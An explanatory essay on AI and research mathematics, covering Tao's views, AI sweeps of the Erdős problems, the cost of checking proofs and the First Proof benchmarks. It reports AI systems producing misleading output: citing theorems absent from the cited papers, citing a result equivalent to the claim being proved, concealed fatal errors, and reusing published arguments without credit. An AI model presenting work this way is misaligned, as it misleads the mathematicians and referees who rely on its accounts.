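Tao's other example was Charles Darwin, whose theory of evolution by natural selection had a large gap because he did not know how heredity works. Tao thought Darwin succeeded partly because he wrote well. He used plain English without equations, drew scattered facts together, and persuaded readers that later scientists would fill the gaps. Newton wrote in Latin and held back some of his best insights from rivals, and his work spread only a couple of decades later, after others had explained it more simply. Tao doubted that anyone could score persuasiveness well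 enough to train on it. Developers already train LLMs on which of two answers people prefer, so that doubt seems misplaced. The bigger problem is that a wrong theory would also score well if it were persuasive.

Patel drew a different lesson from Newton and Darwin. Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687 and Darwin's *Origin of Species* in 1859, although Darwin's idea seems much simpler. The biologist Thomas Huxley called himself stupid for not having thought of it, which nobody ever said about Newton's. The Roman poet Lucretius had suggested something similar in the first century BC, but he had no experiment that would make people pay attention. Patel's explanation is that Newton could test his idea with a short calculation. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so under an inverse-square law it should accelerate towards the Earth 3,600 times more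 slowly:

9.8 ÷ 3,600 = 0.0027 metres per second squared

The Moon's distance and period give the same figure. The evidence for natural selection was also overwhelming, but it had to accumulate, and most of it concerned the past. Patel therefore expects faster progress in fields where tests are quick, even if their ideas are harder. Two books are little evidence for a rule about science, but the rule would explain why AI developers have put so much work into mathematics.

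### Scoring simplicity as well as fit

A score does not have to depend on accuracy alone. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, apply a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. Akaike estimated how well a model will predict new data with the formula

log *L* − *k*

where *L* is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data already collected, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one theory has a log *L* of −60 and 15 parameters, and another has −62 and 10. They score −75 and −72, so the second wins although it fits slightly worse. The penalty is there because a model with many parameters can fit accidents in the data that will not happen again.

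This answers the claim that a machine must reward only accuracy, but it helps Copernicus little. He used slightly more circles than Ptolemy, so a crude count of parts would favour Ptolemy. The formula also deals with random noise in the data, whereas the 5° errors for Mars came from the models. A score closer to Crupi's test would do better, because that test rewards a theory when some of the facts let it predict others. Astronomers could have applied such a test in 1543, and it would have favoured Copernicus.

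But that score is easy to choose now that everyone knows which theory won. A large bonus for simplicity would also have favoured Kepler's nested solids, which had very little to adjust and were wrong. Philosophers still disagree about whether the first Copernicans had good reasons or were lucky. A better score is possible and might often be useful, but one success chosen in hindsight is poor evidence that it would work on the next idea.

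### Which mathematics the argument reaches

Mathematicians can judge whether a proof is correct without waiting for someone like Kepler to improve it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give an example from 2011, when Edward Nelson announced that the Peano axioms, the standard rules of arithmetic, contradict each other. Hardly any mathematicians believed this. Others found a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson acknowledged the flaw and withdrew the claim. They didn't need to consider whether the idea was elegant or what it might lead to, because everyone agreed on what counts as a valid step.

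So the argument from Copernicus does not apply to checking whether a proof is correct, or to other tasks whose results can be tested immediately, such as finding a number with a stated property.

The argument does apply to conjectures, definitions and research programmes. A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but cannot yet prove. Proving it may take a century, and mathematicians have to decide long before then whether to work on it. The value of a definition depends on what people can do with it, since it is neither true nor false. Patel suggested that if an AI system reinvented Descartes's coordinates, which let algebra describe geometry, the idea might appear in Lean as an ordinary function on the real numbers and nobody would notice. A research programme is a bet that a group of questions will turn out to be connected. Copernicus's theory was a bet of this kind, and it would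 have been hard to judge in 1543.

Klowden and Tao make a similar division. They expect computers to take over more of the work of producing checked proofs, and they call heuristics, motivation and experimental evidence "less amenable" to reinforcement learning. One reason is a shortage of examples, since papers report successful proofs but seldom failed attempts. Mathematicians have also been wary of giving unproved ideas a formal place. When Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed a field of "theoretical mathematics" for speculative work, most of their colleagues reacted badly. Klowden and Tao think that reliable automatic checking may make such work safer, because readers could always tell which parts had been proved.

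### Gauss's primes and a language for plausibility

Tao's example of a conjecture that people rightly believed long before it was proved is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss made long lists of primes to look for patterns, and found that they become rarer in a regular way. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This suggests that there are roughly *x*/ln *x* primes up to *x*.

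| Up to | Primes | *x*/ln *x* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 145 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 72,382 | 1.08 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 48,254,942 | 1.05 |

The formula is 8% too low at a million, but the conjecture is only that the ratio approaches 1 as *x* grows. Gauss's observation about density gives a much better estimate. Adding 1/ln *n* for every whole number *n* from 2 to a million gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. Gauss could not prove the conjecture, and nobody did until 1896.

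It led mathematicians to treat the primes as if somebody had picked them at random with the right density. This is useful for questions they cannot settle, such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs that differ by two, like 11 and 13. When Tao spoke in March, nobody had proved that there are. If *n* and *n* + 2 were each prime with a chance of about 1 in ln *n*, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But every prime *n* above 2 is odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of 3, 5 and the other primes, raises the prediction to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. The same model predicts that the pairs never run out, and Tao said mathematicians are "absolutely convinced" of that.

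Lean can check a proof of the twin prime conjecture if somebody writes one, but it cannot express how strongly this evidence supports the conjecture. The semi-formal language Tao wishes for would have to do that.

Probability theory offers a start. Tao mentioned Bayesian methods, which update the odds on a claim as evidence comes in, but the size of the update depends on a guess about how often a false claim would produce the same evidence. Suppose a conjecture passes ten independent tests. If a false conjecture would pass each test half the time, the odds that this one is true rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a false one would pass each test 99% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.1.

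The primes show how bad that guess can be. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that Gauss's better estimate is too low infinitely often, even though it is slightly too high in every large range that anyone has counted. The first case where it is too low lies far beyond any direct count. An AI system rewarded for each conjecture that survived numerical testing would have been rewarded, at every range it tried, for the natural but false conjecture that the estimate is always too high.

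Tao thinks it is hard to get better at judging ideas early partly because there is only one history to learn from, with perhaps a hundred stories of turning points. With records from a million alien civilisations, he said, researchers might be able to measure which strategies lead to progress. As a substitute, he suggested letting many small AI systems develop their own strategies for simple arithmetic problems and studying which early ideas prove useful. Researchers could then see every failure as well as every success, unlike in the history of astronomy. They would still have to find out whether the signs of a good idea in simple arithmetic also apply to research.

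## AI attempts on the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and constantly posed problems, sometimes offering prizes of $10 to several thousand dollars for solutions. Most of the problems are about whole numbers, finite sets or graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. He left them scattered across papers and letters. In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them because he had trouble tracking which ones were solved. He put the list online, thinking that maybe nobody would use it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August 2025 he let visitors comment on each problem, and a community of amateurs and professionals formed.

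The list soon became a public test of AI on open problems. It ranges from remarks that Erdős made once to conjectures that specialists have worked on for decades. Anyone can give the whole list to a model, and the results show how often it fails, which news of a single solution does not. Tao described the results so far as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* in April 2026.

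### What "open" means on the list

Bloom's site can list a problem as open long after somebody solved it, because the label means roughly that at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that the site had 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, with 685 listed as open. They also report using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved. Scientific American later reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly through this kind of literature search.

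Old solutions are easy to mistake for new ones. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got a model to solve problem 333 without human help. He believed it was the first open Erdős problem an AI system had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper.

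Ten days later Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving, by itself, an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and says known methods were enough to solve it.

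### Machines that jump

When Tao spoke to Patel in March, AI had helped to solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems, and some 600 were still open. Almost all of the fifty had basically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, perhaps a few people had tried them casually, and the solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. For about a month, AI had solved some problems on its own, but then those solutions stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem at once, which had produced only minor observations and a few existing results found in the literature. He said that in a systematic study, the success rate on any given problem was "maybe 1% or 2%".

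Tao explained the plateau by describing a mountain range in the dark. Some walls are three, six or fifteen feet high and others are a mile high, but nobody knows which are which. Human climbers go up slowly, leaving markers and looking for ledges. AI tools are like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, so they soon reach the top of every low wall. But they can't jump part of the way, hold on, pull other people up and jump again from there. The model also doesn't retain what it tried from one session to the next.

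How people use the models also matters. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about a question in optimization theory that had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine reports that the model kept giving him wrong proofs, but some of the steps before the errors were correct and looked useful. It took an expert to recognise those steps, which Ryu put into his next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.

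Patel found a reason for optimism in Tao's account. Once a model can solve problems of a certain difficulty, its owner can run a million copies and solve every problem of that difficulty, which no group of people could do. Tao agreed that AI excels at breadth, while human experts excel at depth. He thought mathematicians had organised their subject around a few deep problems because people can't work at that breadth. He wanted them to set much broader classes of problems, let AI make the easy observations, and send experts to the "islands of difficulty" that remained.

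### DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report failures as well as successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, partly on Tao's advice. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a built-in verifier, also a language model, rejects answers it finds faulty. Aletheia returned 212 answers. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas quickly cut these to 27, which a smaller group of experts examined carefully. The team reached a clear verdict on 200 of the 212.

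| Stage | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers returned as possibly correct | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers with a clear verdict | 200 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| New | 5 | 0.7% |

The other 137 gradable answers were fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were of no use because Aletheia had proved something Erdős did not mean to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition. More often, Aletheia had used the wrong one of a technical term's two accepted meanings.

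Problem 123 contains a trap of this kind. Given three whole numbers, each at least 1, with no common factor between any two, the problem is to determine whether every large number is a sum of distinct products of their powers, none of which divides another. If all three numbers are 1, the only possible product is 1, so the answer is trivially no. The developer Colin Snyder ran his own sweep of Erdős problems and lists 27 proposed solutions. For Problem 123, he had to restrict the three numbers to values greater than 1 before proving the statement in Lean.

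Eight of the 13 answers to the intended question were for problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia found five of these solutions there and worked out the other three itself. The solution to one of those three, problem 1089, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős's question.

That left five new solutions. The team had counted nine before it finished searching the literature and consulting outside experts. The number seems to have fallen again since: Quanta Magazine reports four new solutions and nine old ones, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about software that translates proofs into Lean, also reports four new ones. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises.

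Tao's figure of 1% or 2% matches this sweep only if old solutions count as successes. The rate for new solutions was 0.7%, or 0.6% if only four solutions count as new.

### The cost of a confirmed result

If a person has to check every candidate proof, then

cost per confirmed result = (generation cost + checking cost) ÷ share of candidates that are right

where both costs are for one candidate. Suppose a model writes a candidate for $20, an expert spends four hours checking it at $100 an hour, and 2% of candidates are right. (These figures are invented.) Each confirmed result then costs (20 + 400) ÷ 0.02 = $21,000. If generation became free, the cost would fall only to $20,000, because the expert would still have to check 50 candidates for each right one. This is the situation that Tao described in March.

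Tao's rate can't go directly into the formula, however, because it is a share of problems and the formula needs a share of candidates. In DeepMind's sweep, the 13 successes were 1.9% of the problems but 6.5% of the 200 graded answers. People therefore graded about 15 answers per success. Grading an answer to every problem would have raised that to about 54, but Aletheia's verifier had rejected its answers to 488 problems. Some of the rejected answers may have been right, but the team could not have read them all.

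Now suppose that software rejects every wrong candidate and keeps every right one, at an invented cost of $5 each. The expert reads only the right ones, and the cost becomes

(20 + 5) ÷ 0.02 + 400 = $1,650

Most of this now goes to generating and machine-checking 50 candidates. Halving the generation cost would save $500, which is 30% of the new total but only about 2% of the old one. An imperfect filter would still help. If it let through a tenth of the wrong candidates, the expert would read about six candidates for each right one, and the cost would be about $3,600.

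Lean would only partly fix DeepMind's 6.5% success rate, although *LeanMarathon* says that a complete Lean proof closes the gap. Lean filters out incorrect proofs almost perfectly, so it would have removed the 137 flawed answers. Of the remaining 63, 50 answered the wrong question and eight had solutions already in print. People would still have had to examine about five answers for each one that addressed the intended question, and about 13 for each new one.

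These cases would also have been the slow ones, because Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant. They write that formal verification helps with neither. Software could have taken over the large job of checking correctness in this sweep, but the harder job of making those two assessments would have remained.

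### Sweeps checked in Lean

In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent tried only problems whose statements were already written in Lean, so Lean could reject failed proofs. If each attempt cost $300, a guess within the stated range, each success cost about $11,800.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, assessed what the nine results settled. The nine statements came from seven problems, because the collection the agent worked from splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Four of the seven were unambiguously solved. In another, on the density of a set of numbers, the agent disproved the claim for one meaning of "density" and proved it for a second, but the claim for a third meaning is still open. The other two problems also remained open,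 because the agent had proved only some of the parts or a variant. Lean had confirmed all nine proofs, but somebody who knew the problems still had to work out how far the proofs resolved them.

Adamczewski, who works at the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom tried to do that work in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his list that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He selected or reviewed their Lean statements so that a proof would answer the intended question. People therefore review 68 questions instead of an unlimited number of answers. A checking program then accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement from Lean's three standard axioms.

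The test gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Nobody had to read the failed attempts, but at $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, each solution cost about $10,000, nearly all of it for generation. Tao's "almost zero" therefore fairly describes the price of a suggestion but understates the price of a good idea for a hard problem.

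The problems solved in March were mostly obscure, whereas the two solved in September had already interested specialists, though the success rates were similar, at 1% or 2% in March and 3% in September. Further attempts brought the September total to five, including problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18. He conjectured that if all the subsets of a set of *n* positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For example, the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8}, a set of powers of two, have 16 different sums, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for large enough *n*, the fraction can be as small as one likes.

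Repeated attempts show that GPT-6 Astra's low success rate mainly reflects how many problems are within its reach, as Tao's picture of walls suggests. The model resolved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, but none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. If every attempt had had a 3% chance of success, about five of those 172 should have succeeded. Trying again on a problem beyond the model's reach is therefore mostly a waste of money, although two conjectures were each resolved in only one of three attempts. Altogether, the attempts cost more than $220,000 in computing.

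This test can't show whether the models have learned to hold on to partial progress, because only a complete proof or disproof earns credit. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model would get no credit even for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often treat as the final result on that conjecture. The agent could take notes and divide the work among copies of itself, but in an earlier test on other open conjectures, agents with these tools did no better than a basic agent without them.

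### Twenty proofs and no reader

Most people who post on Bloom's site do not run controlled tests. In May 2026, at a Stanford conference, Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, described a backlog of about twenty AI-generated proofs whose submitters said they had no time to check or explain them. He showed a typical comment from someone who had used GPT-5 "many many times" to get a result. The draft had passed several AI checks, and its submitter would be grateful if others looked at it. (The site allows some kinds of AI contributions, unlike several other mathematics forums.)

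The person who posts a solution gets the credit for it, so others have little reason to check the twenty proofs in the backlog. Tao said that volunteers used to spend an hour on each such post, and at that rate twenty people could clear the backlog in an afternoon. Some submissions also need far more than an hour. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he was seeing many more papers of 100 to 200 pages written and checked by AI. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

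Checking is easier when the author understands the proof. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument about problem 1102 that he had found without AI. Tao replied the same day that he saw a flaw, but accepted the argument after van Doorn explained it in the comments. A submitter who has only passed on a model's proof cannot answer such objections, so the reader has to reconstruct the reasoning alone. The checking effort in the formula therefore depends on the submitter as well as on the proof.

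It also depends on how the model writes. Tao's example was a correct proof of about ten pages that Price got from GPT for problem 1196. (An unofficial transcript of the talk has 11196, but Bloom's list has only about 1,200 problems, and Quanta Magazine confirms 1196.) The problem is about how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}.

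One of the key lemmas in Price's proof is Mertens's theorem, but the proof does not cite the theorem. Franz Mertens proved several estimates for sums over the prime numbers in 1874. The best known is that the sum of 1/*p* over the primes *p* up to *x* is about ln ln *x* + 0.26. For the primes up to 100, the sum is 1.80 and the formula gives 1.79. A human author would cite the theorem by name, and a specialist would accept it without checking. GPT proved the lemma from the beginning, so a reader might spend time on a 150-year-old result and mistake it for the new idea.

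Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check what the models give him, but Barreto helped him find mathematicians to read the proof. In May, Price and Barreto published a paper on problem 1196 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. The software described in *LeanMarathon* later formalized the result in 3,988 lines of Lean.

Many other proofs still had no such readers by August. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, wrote that the site and others like it held dozens of AI-generated submissions. He thought many were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had yet volunteered to vouch for them. In several cases the submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. Tao had meanwhile stepped away from the site's community to get his own work done, Quanta Magazine reports, which left one fewer person to check the proofs.

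### After the March plateau

The plateau was short. In his Stanford talk, Tao said that progress had picked up again in the past month or so and that the release of GPT-5.5 was a big factor. He had told Patel to expect this, since people would try the list again after the next big advance in the models and solve "a few more" problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counted the entries on a public wiki where Tao tracked AI contributions. By 30 June the wiki listed 57 problems that AI had worked on alone and another 116 that people had worked on with AI. Tao didn't say exactly what his count of fifty in March included, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

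The totals for the whole list changed less dramatically.

| Date | Problems | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 10 September 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The September figures come from *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026), an online tracker that also counts 318 solutions checked in Lean. In a little over ten months, the number of solved problems rose by 156, but the number of unsolved ones fell by only 40 because Bloom kept adding problems to the list. The solved total includes work done without AI and solutions found in old papers. It grew faster in the three months before February than in the six or so months after, so the totals alone would suggest that AI progress slowed down.

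However, they give every problem the same weight. For that reason, Bloom had long criticised using his list to measure AI progress, and many of the early AI solutions were small changes to well-known techniques. But he and Adamczewski call the AI solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 a watershed, because each problem was famous in its field and had been the subject of many papers and partial results. OpenAI announced the solution to problem 90, which concerns distances between points in the plane, on 20 May, two months after Tao's interview came out.

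The later results came faster. *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that in October an unreleased OpenAI model produced 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, so the September count is probably too low for December. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) now calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Tao's contrast between AI breadth and human depth described the March models well, but by the end of the year it no longer held for solving problems.

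Explaining the solutions did not speed up in the same way. Bloom wrote informal accounts of the five proofs from his own test and posted them on the site. While trying to understand the disproof of problem 1, he recast its matrices as lattices, regular grids of points, which he found more natural. Lean had already verified all five proofs, but Bloom and Adamczewski describe the accounts as placeholders until human experts write proper papers.

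## First Proof: AI answers marked by expert referees

DeepMind was unusual in counting its failures when it went through the Erdős problems. In August, Tao complained of "severe reporting bias" in the public evidence on AI and mathematics, because people announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost.

The answer to a published problem may also already be in a model's training data or on a web page it can find. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found papers that Bloom didn't know about, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

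Eleven mathematicians set up the First Proof project to get better evidence. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, describes them as frustrated with an industry that claimed results without transparency. They planned to test AI on questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet published.

### The first batch

On 5 February 2026 the group posted ten questions with encrypted answers and unlocked the answers about a week later. Each answer was a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most of the questions were small steps in larger projects. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models struggled to answer many of the questions in a single attempt.

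Anyone could enter. The organisers did not enforce rules or mark the answers, so the batch has no official score, only the entrants' own counts and other experts' assessments.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. A week after the deadline, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five proofs as probably right. The company had also expected its proof for problem 2 to be right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff had sometimes told the model which strategies to retry, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The five proofs therefore don't give a success rate for an unaided model, and nobody recorded how much time experts spent on them.

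Google DeepMind's Aletheia released answers to six questions. *RMA* (2026), a paper about another AI system, reports that experts unanimously judged five of them correct and found the sixth inconclusive. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, researchers outside the companies, reported in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that they had solved two problems with AI but were still auditing the proofs.

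Aletheia wrote two versions of its answer to problem 7, one valid and one not. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the mistake in the invalid one as a "highly concealed, fatal error".

### The second batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited thirty referees. Mathematicians contributed unpublished questions with proofs of at most eight pages, and an expert checked each human proof. The contributors also tried their questions on several models, for up to 30 minutes each. In those trials, no model solved any of the ten questions that the organisers chose, so the scores don't measure the share of everyday research questions that AI can answer.

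The organisers then tested four systems that used only models available to the public by 28 May. Each had one attempt at each question and 24 hours for all ten, with no human help. Referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to mark the answers, which carried animal names so that only the editors knew which system had written them. Two or three referees read each answer and gave it one of four grades:

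- essentially flawless
- minor revisions, if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix any errors without a second look
- major revisions, if the strategy might work but needed significant repair
- reject

The first two grades counted as a pass, and passing in effect depended only on correctness. Referees also commented on the writing and citations, but the organisers told them to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than minor revisions, however bad the exposition.

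Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once for each question.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Passed | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
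| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine answers because OpenAI's service kept failing on problem 6. Technical faults also disrupted Momus. Tao is one of the UCLA system's principal investigators.

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, but no system passed on more than six. ChatGPT's answers cost between $8 and $16 each, and ProofCouncil's between $36 and $951. ProofCouncil spent 27 times as much as ChatGPT and got one more pass. It might have got two more if the service had not failed.

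Nature reported that the systems "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". That comparison is unfair to the systems because the organisers used only problems that somebody had already solved, so the humans were guaranteed a score of ten out of ten. The humans also had much longer. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four or five months into the work that produced problem 6. ChatGPT solved it for $11, and the referees judged its proof essentially flawless.

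### One question, four answers

Problem 3, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, can be stated in terms of a vote. Several shareholders own a company, and each independently votes yes with probability *p*. For which values of *p* do the yes voters hold at least a fraction *p* of the shares with probability at least *p*, however the shares are divided?

It fails for *p* = 0.6, because if two people own half each, both must vote yes, and the chance of that is 0.6² = 0.36. It also fails for *p* = 0.4, because with three equal owners, at least two must vote yes, and the chance of that is 0.352. It holds for *p* = 1/2 and may well hold for every *p* up to 1/3, but nobody has proved that. Milojević and Sudakov proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and still only partly solved.

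ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the statement holds for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9, which seems to be new. It missed the connection to the older conjecture. All three referees asked for minor revisions.

The UCLA system and ChatGPT seemed to do better, with arguments that covered the whole range up to 1/3. Each argument depended on two lemmas that the system attributed to published work, but the cited sources don't appear to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas and noticed that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas is an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as the one Milojević and Sudakov had used. They rejected both answers, as well as the one from Momus, which repeated a published argument without credit and then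 wrongly claimed that the statement holds only for 0 and the fractions 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Someone who compared only the four answers' claims would have ranked two wrong answers above the correct one. The correct answer did not settle the question, but it passed because what it proved was true and partly new. A pass in this test therefore does not always mean that the system solved the problem.

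### Convincing errors

The answers tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest step only briefly, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". For problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the one ChatGPT cited was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove. The rest of the proof followed trivially, so a referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong.

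Problem 5 was about whether an equation with random disturbances can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that it can't. At the key step, it cited a result as true everywhere when the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of exceptions with probability zero. The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a correct argument that differed from the contributors' own, and its three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

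Three systems solved problem 2 by closely following a paper by Richard Schwartz, in places down to its labels T, B, D and H, and two of them didn't cite it. One referee, evidently Schwartz, was better placed than other readers to spot this, and called the omission "pretty shocking". The proofs still passed because they were correct.

The referees mostly agreed. The editors' summaries mention no answer that one referee passed and another failed, though the referees were in the same building and could ask each other for clarification. They disagreed more about how serious a failure was. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They then debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the answer, and the editors rejected it.

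### What the marking cost

Abouzaid and colleagues give the computing cost of almost every answer but do not say how many hours any referee worked, which is the number that matters most for Tao's claim.

A rough estimate is possible. If all thirty referees worked eight hours on both days, they spent 480 hours on 39 answers, or about 12 hours per answer. At $100 an hour, that comes to $48,000, about five times the $9,116 spent on computing. The ratio varies widely between systems:

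| System | Computing per answer | Checking per answer (estimate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $12 | $1,230 | 105 |
| Princeton Momus | $101 | $1,230 | 12 |
| ProofCouncil | $354 | $1,230 | 3.5 |
| UCLA Moonshot | $480 | $1,230 | 2.6 |

The hours and the hourly rate are guesses, and some answers surely took much less time to check than others. But even if checking cost only a quarter of the estimate, it cost over 25 times as much as generating the answer for ChatGPT. At that figure, checking the UCLA system's answers would have cost less than generating them. Tao's "almost zero" is therefore accurate for a single request to a model, but not for a harness that spends hundreds of dollars on each question.

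Checking a proof of an open problem would probably take longer, because at least some of these referees had seen the human solution and most read several answers to the same question. Repairs also take time. One referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10, which had cost $673 to generate.

Software might take over some of this work. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model split a proof into small blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check them one at a time. They tested this method on 16 of the First Proof answers, in which referees had marked 24 errors. At any given rate of false alarms, it found more errors than a model that read the whole proof at once. But it still relies on a language model's judgment, with no guarantee like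 Lean's, and the researchers needed the referees' reports to measure its accuracy.

### The third batch

In October the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct answers, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models.

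| System | Main model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. A harness did not always help, since MerLean did worse than the model it was built on. Humanize used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

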